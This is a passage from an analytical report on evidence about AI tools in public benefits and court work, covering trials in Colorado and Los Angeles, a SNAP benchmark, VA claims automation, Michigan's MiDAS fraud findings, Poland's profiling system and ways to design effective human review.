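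Claimants' data had to stay on the state's own secure system, so the team could not use commercial models that run on their makers' servers. Instead, it trained LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 46,000 examples from claims handled by the most experienced adjudicators.

Eight adjudicators then drafted questions for 200 past claims. Four of them worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator switched conditions from week to week, so that differences in skill wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the tool. This produced 788 drafts. Six quality assurance staff and managers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the questions the agency had originally sent and unedited drafts by the model.

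With the tool, adjudicators finished a draft four seconds sooner on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8) but followed up in 87% of claims with or without it. The tool helped them confirm quickly that there was little to ask on simple claims, but on complicated ones they spent the time it saved editing its draft.

| Drafts compared | Which the reviewers preferred | Comparisons |
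|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool, or staff alone | No clear preference | 750 |
| Staff with the tool, or the model alone | Staff with the tool | 202 |
| Model alone, or the questions originally sent | Model 54%, original 31% | 90 |
| Staff alone in the trial, or the questions originally sent | Staff in the trial 56%, original 26% | 105 |

The model's lead over the original questions is suggestive at best, because a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if reviewers had no preference.

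The tool did seem to help two adjudicators, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. They asked about one more question per claim when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts the two wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. That would be valuable to an agency with many new staff. But the group has only two people, and the researchers formed it from survey answers, so the result supports running another trial more than it supports buying the tool.

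The trial also measured the quality of questions rather than the accuracy of decisions. The claims were old, so nobody sent the new questions, and nobody knows what the answers would have been.

### Why simpler evaluations would have misled

In Colorado's trial, the model's drafts beat the state's old questions by 54% to 31%, but drafts by staff without the tool beat them by more, 56% to 26%. Without that control group, Colorado would probably have concluded that the tool improved its work. Something about the trial itself produced the improvement. Magesh and colleagues suggest that managers may have picked unusually good adjudicators, that nobody in the trial had a backlog to clear, and that people take more care when they know someone is studying them.

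A satisfaction survey would also have misled the agency. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, and half thought it saved time.

Agencies often have only a before-and-after comparison. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes adding AI document checks to a Portuguese programme that refunds people for energy-saving home improvements. Reviewers became about 20% more productive, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The team takes the fall as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That may be right, since matching invoices to forms suits software. But the tool was introduced partway through the reviewing, so reviewers had also had more practice by then, and the later applications may have been easier.

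The comparison with the control group in Colorado could also understate how much the model's drafts help. Members of that group had time to think, and staff facing a backlog might gain more from a decent first draft. Magesh and colleagues go further and say the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That seems generous, because the reviewers preferred the work of unaided staff to the model's own drafts.

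### Which Colorado findings apply to newer models

The trial found no gain in time or quality, and this is the result most likely to be out of date, because current models are far stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Staff spent their time editing the drafts, and better drafts should need less editing. The trial would have to be repeated to find out how much time a current model would save.

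The warnings about evaluation apply to any model. Volunteers in a quiet room would still do better than the same agency's staff on a busy day, and staff could still like a tool that saves them no time. There may also be a limit to how much any model can improve the questions experienced staff ask when they have plenty of time. A better model would have to help these staff mainly by making them faster.

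### How well language models answer SNAP questions

The best public measure of current models in this field is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. It contains 459 questions of the kind SNAP claimants ask, covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts validated 2,931 criteria for good answers. Vals AI publishes scores on a random 230 of the questions. In the most realistic version, the model can search the web and ask follow-up questions, a second AI model plays the claimant, and a third grades the conversation. The score is the share of criteria met.

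As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. The best model in the original June study had scored 68.1%. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, less than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, less than the older GPT 5.5 at 60.9%. An agency that tests one version of a model and then accepts an automatic upgrade may get a worse tool.

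A score of 77% means that a model met 77% of the criteria, not that it got 77% of answers fully right. The average question has between six and seven criteria. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them on only about 19% of questions (0.77 to the power of 6.4). Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the true share should be higher.

A missed criterion isn't always harmful, either. One sample question asks how long benefits stay on a Missouri claimant's card after eligibility ends. Federal rules allow two methods for setting this limit, and the experts wanted the answer to give the one Missouri uses. The model couldn't find Missouri's method on the state's public pages and said so. It then advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both methods. Presumably the answer would lose a mark, but no claimant would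 lose benefits by following it.

The grading is also imprecise. The AI grader agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the 124 criteria that both marked, and it was usually stricter when they disagreed. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little.

Experts who looked at the failures found three common causes:

- The answer depended on how a particular state or county office works, for example how to rebook a missed interview.
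- The rules had recently changed, as they have for immigrants under H.R. 1.
- Several rules interacted, such as household composition, deductions and a state's own income threshold.

Scores on denials were especially low, but the published results include only three questions on that topic, too few to support a conclusion.

Asking questions helped the models much more than searching the web. In the June study, models that gave a single reply without web search met 28% of criteria on average. Web search raised this to 33%, and a conversation without web search raised it to 53%. With both, the average was 58%. A model that replies at once lacks details of the claimant's circumstances, which a web search can't supply. This supports Colorado's decision to work on fact-finding, even though its first tool didn't help much.

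Vals AI concludes that nothing in its results suggests AI should be trusted with benefits guidance. The scores can't settle whether it should be, because the benchmark has no human baseline. A model that met 77% of the criteria would be an improvement if call centre staff met 60% of them, but dangerous if staff met 95%. An experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles, covered in the next section, tested people directly. Speed also matters, since waits at state offices routinely exceed an hour. Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time per question, while Kimi K3 scored 68.2% in about seven minutes per question.

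The benchmark also tests models that rely on public websites. A caseworker's tool with access to the state's internal manuals might do better, particularly on local procedure. Agencies that have to keep data in-house are less restricted than Colorado was, since the open model MiniMax-M3 scored 64.1% in the June study, four points behind the leader.

### A clearer gain in court work

In July 2026, a trial of similar assistance found gains in both accuracy and speed. The trial covered default judgments, which courts give to creditors when defendants don't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the main protection against a bad claim is a court attorney who has about four minutes to check the file.

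Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. The court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of them and reduced the award in 10%, and 32% needed corrections before any judgment. The team then built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each of seven legal requirements, the tool recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passage in the file that supports its answer.

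The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% without the tool and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Review with the tool was 26% faster on average, and 24% to 34% faster on the five requirements where the saving was statistically clear. The tool alone was about 93% accurate, roughly one point below the students using it, and that difference could be due to chance.

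Worledge and colleagues also counted errors in both directions.

| Defect in the case | Faulty cases caught, without and with the tool | Sound cases passed, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse judgment (11 cases) | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% |
| Award is too high (18 cases) | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% |
| Papers need correcting (44 cases) | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% |

The tool helped students catch inflated awards and made them less likely to object to papers that were in order. On the most serious defects, they improved by only one case out of 11.

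The result probably differs from Colorado's mainly because of the task. Whether a sworn statement supports the date of a last payment has an answer in the file, and a reader who follows the link can check it in seconds. A draft question about why someone quit has no right answer to check against, so the adjudicator still has to think the claim through. The students also had a stronger model and were new to the work, and their inexperience fits with Colorado's gains among its weaker adjudicators. The study's design may have made the tool look slightly better than it was, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes, which penalised slow readers.

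Court staff could gain more or less than the students did, because staff know the work better but have less than half as much time. The team is planning a year-long study with the court.

Comparing a typed wage with a pay stub in benefits work is much more like the task in the court trial than the one in Colorado. The court trial therefore gives some reason to think AI flags like those in Chohlas-Wood's simulation could help.

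### Faster decisions for veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI on a much larger scale, but the evidence about the effects is much weaker. Its Automated Decision Support tool gathers records for disability claims and checks them against the rules. For a Navy veteran, it might check the dates of service and whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, because being that close can make it easier to qualify. The claims processor then sees screens marking which requirements the veteran has met.

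At a House hearing in April 2026, VA official Margarita Devlin said that claims were taking an average of 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reported that she also told lawmakers the automation "will not deny a claim". The automation could still contribute to a wrongful denial if it misses a record and the processor doesn't look for it. VA responds that processors can always go and find what is missing.

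It is unclear how much of the 60-day improvement came from AI, because other things changed too. NOTUS reports that VA hired 7,300 extra claims processors under President Biden, an increase of more than half. Pending claims had already fallen by nearly half between early 2024 and January 2025, when Devlin's comparison begins. VA has since lost 2,400 processors, so the rest of the improvement must have come from something other than staff numbers. AI is one possible cause, but VA also brought back mandatory overtime and pressed staff to meet production targets.

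Average processing time can also fall because staff deny claims too quickly, much as Indiana's call centres recommended early denials to improve their figures. If a veteran appeals, the time is counted from zero again. VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. In that quarter it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same quarter two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. Those figures are a good reason to audit the denials, but they don't show that the denials were wrong, since the mix of claims may have changed.

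### VA's two accuracy rates

Devlin told the hearing that accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this is the rate for individual issues, such as one injury, and that only 83.31% of whole claims were free of errors. The two figures are consistent. If a claim has three issues and each has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%. VA prefers the issue rate because it shows where the mistakes are. The whole-claim rate is closer to what a veteran experiences, though under it a small slip counts the same as a lost pension.

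Neither figure measures AI's effect on accuracy. The whole-claim accuracy rate has risen from about 79% in 2024, which counts against the idea that automation has made decisions much worse. The War Horse reports that accuracy has been below VA's target for more than a decade, so the problem predates the tool. VA's inspector general says its auditors find more errors than VA's own reviewers, who use a limited checklist.

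Critics mostly rely on reports from people who see the decisions. Representative Maxine Dexter told the hearing that the officers who help veterans in her district with claims thought errors were increasing. She submitted a decision that cited Google on whether a veteran could work and then included text that looked AI-generated. In July, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported a lawmaker's statement that some VA employees had seen the technology produce incorrect information. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that employees said the tool's mistakes could delay or deny benefits.

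These people use the tool or deal with its results, so there is little reason to doubt that it makes mistakes. Their accounts can't show how often it makes them, or whether staff working alone would make fewer.

### What VA's inspectors found

The VA inspector general's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version of this approach, in which software summarised blood pressure readings for staff deciding hypertension claims. Staff decided 16 of 60 claims (27%) inaccurately, and the summaries didn't reduce how much they had to read. With so few claims, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. The inspectors had no comparison group of claims decided without the summaries. They recommended that VA study whether automation was faster and better than the traditional process, according to MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System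 Made Errors*, an article from an association of military officers. The figures officials gave Congress in 2026 still didn't show whether it was.

Since 2020, VA has also used software to approve, without a human decision, some claims from the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, approves the payment and writes the letter. It sends every claim it can't approve to staff, which is close to what supporters of automatic approval recommend for Medicaid.

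VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that the system approved 8,100 claims in a year and that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more. Most approvals had enough evidence, and many defects were minor, such as listing information in the wrong order. More seriously, at least 7,000 notices omitted findings in the survivor's favour, which bind VA if it looks at the claim again.

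The report also weakens the argument that an agency can fix an error in shared code once for everyone. A VA analyst reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions didn't list all the evidence. VA closed the analyst's report that month without changing anything, and the inspectors found the same defect years later. VA's quality checks were unlikely to catch it, because their checklist for automated decisions omits legal requirements that reviewers check in staff decisions. The service director of Disabled American Veterans told Task & Purpose that the group still supports automation based on fixed rules, provided human oversight is strong enough to spot errors.

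The inspectors didn't measure how often staff make the same mistakes on survivors' claims, so the report can't show that the software is worse. On other claims, staff certainly make serious errors of their own:

- In claims from veterans who say their disabilities prevent them from working, VA OIG (2024) estimated that processing errors caused $84.7 million in underpayments and at least $9.8 million in overpayments.
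- A third of the cases in which VA reduced disability payments had errors, according to a 2026 inspector general's report that the American Legion Department of California describes.
- VA made at least one error in 17,900 disability cases in the year to May 2025, and Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment*, reports that the errors led VA to pay too much.

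None of these estimates separates claims that involved AI from those that didn't. VA plans to extend its tool to more conditions, and it could measure the tool's effect by first using it on a random half of the eligible claims and comparing them with the rest.

### What a fair test needs

Staff with and without the software should decide the same claims. Otherwise, one group may get easier ones. Using the same claims also makes the test cheaper, because an independent expert has fewer to decide again. Suppose staff get 10% of claims wrong without the software and 7% wrong with it, and both figures include the same 5% that are too hard for them either way. If an agency gives each group its own 1,000 claims, the expert has to decide 2,000. If both groups decide the same claims, about 450 are enough for the same confidence in the result, because differences in how many hard claims each group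 gets no longer affect the comparison.

Past claims work well for comparing the accuracy of staff and software when the file already contains everything the decision needs. They can't show whether asking a better question would have produced a better answer. To find that out, an agency has to assign new claims at random and follow them to the final decision.

The control group has to work at the same time and under the same pressure as the staff using the software. Colorado's unaided staff did much better than the agency's past work, so a comparison with last year's figures can make software appear to have caused an improvement it didn't. A trial without a backlog can also hide a real benefit. If the agency might later drop the human check, the trial should include software alone as a third group.

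The people who judge the results shouldn't have seen the software's output. In the Portuguese team's work on a separate programme of business grants, the similarity between reviewers' summaries and the AI's rose from 0.77 to 0.99 (where 1 means identical) once reviewers had the tool. The team treats this as better alignment, but reviewers who start from the AI's text will agree with it whether or not it is accurate.

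Finally, the test has to report errors against claimants separately from errors in their favour. Most of SNAP's measured payment error is overpayment, but in the VA claims from veterans who said they couldn't work, underpayments made up about 90% of the estimated dollar errors. An agency that tested a tool on those claims and counted only overpayments would miss most of the dollar errors.

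## Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Staff can become more accurate on average with software and still miss most of its mistakes, because correct suggestions can raise the average even if staff accept every wrong one. To separate the effects of correct and wrong suggestions, researchers have to know in advance which ones are wrong and then see how staff respond to them.

### The Los Angeles experiment

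Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who advise people on SNAP and many other programmes and help them apply. They don't decide claims, and they have less training in SNAP than the government staff who do.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules and was asked not to look anything up. The topics came from errors that quality control auditors find in real cases, so the questions were hard. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and whether they are disabled.

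A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers chose which ones would be right, so that each caseworker's chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate. The results therefore don't depend on how good any particular model was.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
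|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the low-quality chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy on average, and the best ones raised it by 27 percentage points. But wrong suggestions lowered it a lot. The next table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Guessing at random would get 20% to 25% of them right.

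| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have known the answer, but only 30 gave it after the software suggested a wrong one. This tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong is called *automation bias*, and it did the most harm on these easy questions.

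The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They didn't follow inaccurate chatbots significantly less often than accurate ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores, so having senior staff do the checking might not help much.

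### Why better suggestions stopped helping

Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% if they had followed every suggestion, but they scored 76%. This gap appeared when chatbots were about 80% accurate and was widest when they were more than 90% accurate. On hard questions, even caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. This is *under-reliance*, the tendency to reject or ignore a machine's correct output.

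If a chatbot that is 85% accurate answered 100 questions like the 35 in the table, caseworkers would still get about 23 wrong of the 85 with a correct suggestion, and about 12 wrong of the 15 with an incorrect one. That makes 35 errors, compared with 62 if the caseworkers had no help and 15 if they always copied the chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that failing to use correct suggestions is a much larger problem than accepting wrong ones.

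In this experiment, the person removed a few of the software's errors and added more of their own, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to make accurate software safer. A caseworker also does things the test didn't measure, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood the question.

### When suggestions do more good than harm

These figures can also show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it is worth using. Let a be the share of suggestions that are right, R the caseworkers' accuracy with a right suggestion, W their accuracy with a wrong one, and U their accuracy unaided. Suggestions help if

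a × R + (1 − a) × W > U

which means that a has to be above (U − W) / (R − W). For easy questions, that is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. The threshold is about 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. A mediocre chatbot can help a lot with rules that staff don't know, while making them worse at rules they do know.

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services. The chatbot was 85% accurate on the multiple-choice questions, but only 76% accurate on the same questions without answer options. If it were 76% accurate on easy questions, caseworkers would get about 72% of them right with the chatbot and 75% without it. The chatbot is presumably better than its average on easy questions, though, so an agency should measure accuracy separately for each kind of question.

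The thresholds are rough, especially the one for easy questions, which is based on only four questions. The researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had answered them, so some probably seemed easy only because the control group got lucky. That would make the 81% too high, and bad luck could make the 17% too low. The researchers also chose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one as suggestions, so the suggestions weren't typical.

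Real reviewers should do better than this in some ways, because the caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question and had no policy manual or case file. More than a third failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, though their accuracy wasn't significantly different from everyone else's. But people at work are often distracted too, which is why Gosciak and colleagues kept those caseworkers in the main results.

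The case for reviewing refusals depends heavily on whether reviewers do better than these caseworkers. The earlier threshold for reviewing a refusal, a 2.1% chance of error, was based on reviewers correcting half of all errors and wrongly overturning 1% of correct decisions. If reviewers did only as well as these caseworkers did on easy questions, correcting 30% of errors and wrongly overturning 15% of correct decisions, the threshold would rise to about 21%. That is above the 17% of SNAP adverse decisions that were inaccurate in fiscal 2023. Most of the increase comes from the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If they corrected 30% of errors but overturned only 1% of correct decisions, the threshold would be 3.5%.

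### The chatbot in daily use

Nava also tried its chatbot in real work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot drew its answers from approved sources, linked to them, and was designed to indicate when it had no answer.

About 65% of the caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. Use was highest at organisations where staff took an active part in training and managers and colleagues kept encouraging them. There were some signs that the chatbot made the work less stressful and easier to learn, but too few people answered the final survey to be sure.

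Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. That estimate is a relative increase, from 49% to about 69% of answers correct, and seems to come from the experiment, in which every question came with a suggestion. A caseworker who opens the chatbot once a week will benefit much less, though they may open it mainly for the hard questions, where it helps most.

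### How MiDAS decided that people had committed fraud

The best-known failure of automation in US benefits also includes a rare comparison between findings made by software alone and findings that staff had handled. Michigan's MiDAS system made automatic findings of fraud from 2013 to 2015. The opinion in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

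1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with people's claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, MiDAS concluded that the claimant had deliberately deceived the agency. If the claimant did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same conclusion, even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional.
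4. It sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal or pay, it took tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The program could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. It also sent questionnaires to people who had no reason to expect them. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she said she never saw it. A year later MiDAS produced notices charging her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

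Many of the discrepancies weren't real. When the agency had only an employer's total for a quarter, it could spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, the agency would calculate wages of $500 for every week. An honest claim would look like fraud because the person would seem to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

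### Whether Michigan's staff caught the errors

The familiar 93% error rate covers only the first part of the state's review, less than half of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state ultimately reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

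People whose cases were reversed may still have owed money. In most of these cases, they had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so they should not have faced a fraud penalty.

These figures are not enough to conclude that investigators roughly halved the error rate, because they leave out any accusations that investigators dismissed and because the two groups of cases may have been different to begin with. Suppose the computer sent investigators 1,000 cases with the same mix as the findings it made alone, 850 false and 150 true. For 44% of the remaining findings to be false, the investigators would have had to dismiss about 732 of the false ones, or 86%, while keeping all the true ones. But if the computer sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were false, they could have approved everything and ended up with the same error rate. The share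 of false accusations that investigators caught could be anywhere from 0 to 86%, or outside that range if they also dismissed real fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so talking to the accused person may have helped more than looking at the file did.

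The two groups aren't always easy to tell apart either. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the computer log showed the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, and entries within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The 44% is still alarming, whatever share of the mistakes investigators caught. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals when the state was about halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement. The state had reversed 47.5% of the cases reviewed by then. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

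About 34 of every 100 findings that staff had handled failed because of the averaging rule, and about 13 failed for other reasons. An investigator who carefully followed the agency's policy would have confirmed those 34. The court found that staff could make fraud findings using the same "logic trees" as the software, including the rule that silence meant guilt. A reviewer who applies the software's own rule can catch data errors but not a fault in the rule. This supports auditors' argument that somebody has to test the rule itself.

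### What happened to the people MiDAS accused

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes people still failing credit checks years later.

A class action by about 3,000 of them ended in a $20 million settlement, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced its final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. That July, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still reminding people to return a document by August 19 to qualify for money (*Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release*, 2024).

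Claimants did worse in the federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained. The appeals court ruled for the two agency supervisors they had sued, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023).

Michigan has since changed its law. The *Michigan Employment Security Act* now prohibits the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer identified. An employee has to "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The agency also set out to replace the software. In a letter to the state's auditors, its director put the cost of the new system at $78 million (Dale, 2023).

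The law would prevent a repeat of the overnight findings, but it would do less to prevent errors from a bad rule like wage averaging, unless "independently" means the employee may question the rule as well as the result.

### Poland's override rate

An agency can check whether staff are really reviewing the software's results by counting how often they overrule them. Poland kept this count for a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014. The groups determined what help each person could apply for, and the third group, about 30% of people, got very little. The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or change the result.

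AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks changed just under one in 100 of the software's results. Most lacked time to think decisions through and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that the rules also made it hard to change a person's category.

Staff should rarely overrule software that is right 99% of the time, so a low override rate doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping. But it does limit the share of the software's mistakes they can have corrected. If the software was wrong in 5% of cases and staff changed 1%, they corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes, or at most a twentieth if it was wrong in 20%. Poland had no agreed right answers to check the software against, so nobody can say which error rate is closer to the truth.

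Other evidence suggests that the clerks weren't simply satisfied with the results. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes. Some offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. If they did that by choosing different answers during the interview, the change would not be recorded as an override.

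Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use, and the government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

### Whether people trust software more than experts

Experiments in the Netherlands seem at first to contradict the Los Angeles results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than an equivalent one from a human expert. They found no evidence of this automation bias, and a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result.

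The two studies measure different things, though. The Los Angeles study compared people who saw wrong advice from a chatbot with people who saw no advice. The Dutch experiments compared two sources of advice. People could rely too much on both sources, to the same degree, and show no bias towards the machine. In that case, replacing the software's recommendation with a colleague's wouldn't help. The attorneys who checked human judges' draft decisions at the veterans' board also made no measurable difference.

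In the second Dutch experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal about an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually careful.

### Links to the evidence

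The simplest remedy is to let reviewers check the software's answer against its source. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should quote the policy it relies on, word for word. Earlier research they cite found that citations increase people's trust in an answer, but that trust is useful only if the answer is right. Gosciak's team is now testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate.

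The best support so far comes from the students' gains in the court trial, where the tool linked each recommendation to a passage in the file. But the trial didn't test the tool without links, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the links.

General warnings that the software can be wrong look less promising. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier studies that such warnings work, and the warnings may also make people ignore good advice. One of those studies tested the kind of warning that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required for risk scores in *Loomis*. Confidence scores, which estimate how likely the software is to be right, can increase trust without improving accuracy if people and the software tend to make the same mistakes.

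### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Researchers call methods like this *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before accepting advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. That experiment didn't involve benefits staff.

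The Los Angeles figures suggest that having staff answer first would work for easy questions. Suppose software answers 100 of these questions and gets 90 right. Staff will be right about 75% of the time, so they will disagree with at least seven or eight of the software's ten wrong answers and about 22 of its 90 right ones. The agency can then look up the answers to the roughly 30 disputed questions instead of all 100 and find most of the errors.

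Deciding first would work badly on hard questions. Staff would disagree with about 70 of the software's 90 right answers, because their own first answers would be little better than guesses. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the software was meant to save. It therefore makes most sense for decisions that staff understand well and that do serious harm when they are wrong, such as ending a benefit because someone is recorded as dead.

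### Training and planted errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than members of the public and judged AI more realistically. The study suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. But the army selects its cadets, so they may differ from the public in many other ways, and the decisions were military. A better test would be to train a random half of an agency's reviewers and compare them with the rest.

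An agency could also plant cases with known mistakes in reviewers' queues and count how many the reviewers catch, as some employers test staff with fake phishing emails. It would need to make sure that no planted case could affect a real claimant. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the catch rate, c, to within about ten percentage points. Earlier calculations had to assume a value for c. The agency should also plant correct cases that look suspicious, because otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by objecting to everything.

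Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors make benefits reviewers more careful. Planted errors do at least give staff prompt feedback on whether they were right to trust the software, which they usually lack. The main risk is that invented errors will be easier to spot than real ones, so an agency should copy them from mistakes its auditors have found.

### Time and authority to overrule

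Few experiments have tested how much time reviewers need, but 37 seconds seems too short to phone a claimant. In 15% of the interim reversals in Michigan's review, the agency reached the claimant and got information it hadn't had before. That was about 1,000 people, or 7% of all the findings it had reviewed by then. More reading time alone wouldn't have cleared them, because the information wasn't in the file.

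Having more time also does little to help a reviewer who is afraid to disagree. When Michigan was planning MiDAS, the consulting firm CSG recommended that the software propose decisions for examiners to review. Examiners could accept a proposal themselves but would need a manager's approval to reject it, so the easiest way to clear a queue would be to accept every accusation. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants.

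No trial in benefits work seems to have compared override rules, but the Polish and Michigan examples suggest that, at least, rejecting a proposed refusal should take no more work than accepting it, and managers shouldn't treat a high override rate as a fault in the employee. Reviewers also need a way to challenge the rule behind a result. Even if an investigator in Michigan had noticed that averaging wages made honest people look guilty, clearing one claimant would have left thousands of others accused. The investigator would have needed someone who could suspend the rule and reopen the earlier cases.

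## Which cases a person should check

Even reviewers who are free to overrule the software don't have time to check every claim. An agency has to choose which claims they check, and any method of choosing will leave some errors unchecked.

A hypothetical agency approves 1,000 cases and refuses 300 in one month. It pays the wrong amount in 160 of the approved cases: 100 because of something visible in the file, such as a mistyped wage, and 60 because of something missing from it, such as a job the claimant never mentioned. Thirty-six of the refusals are wrong.

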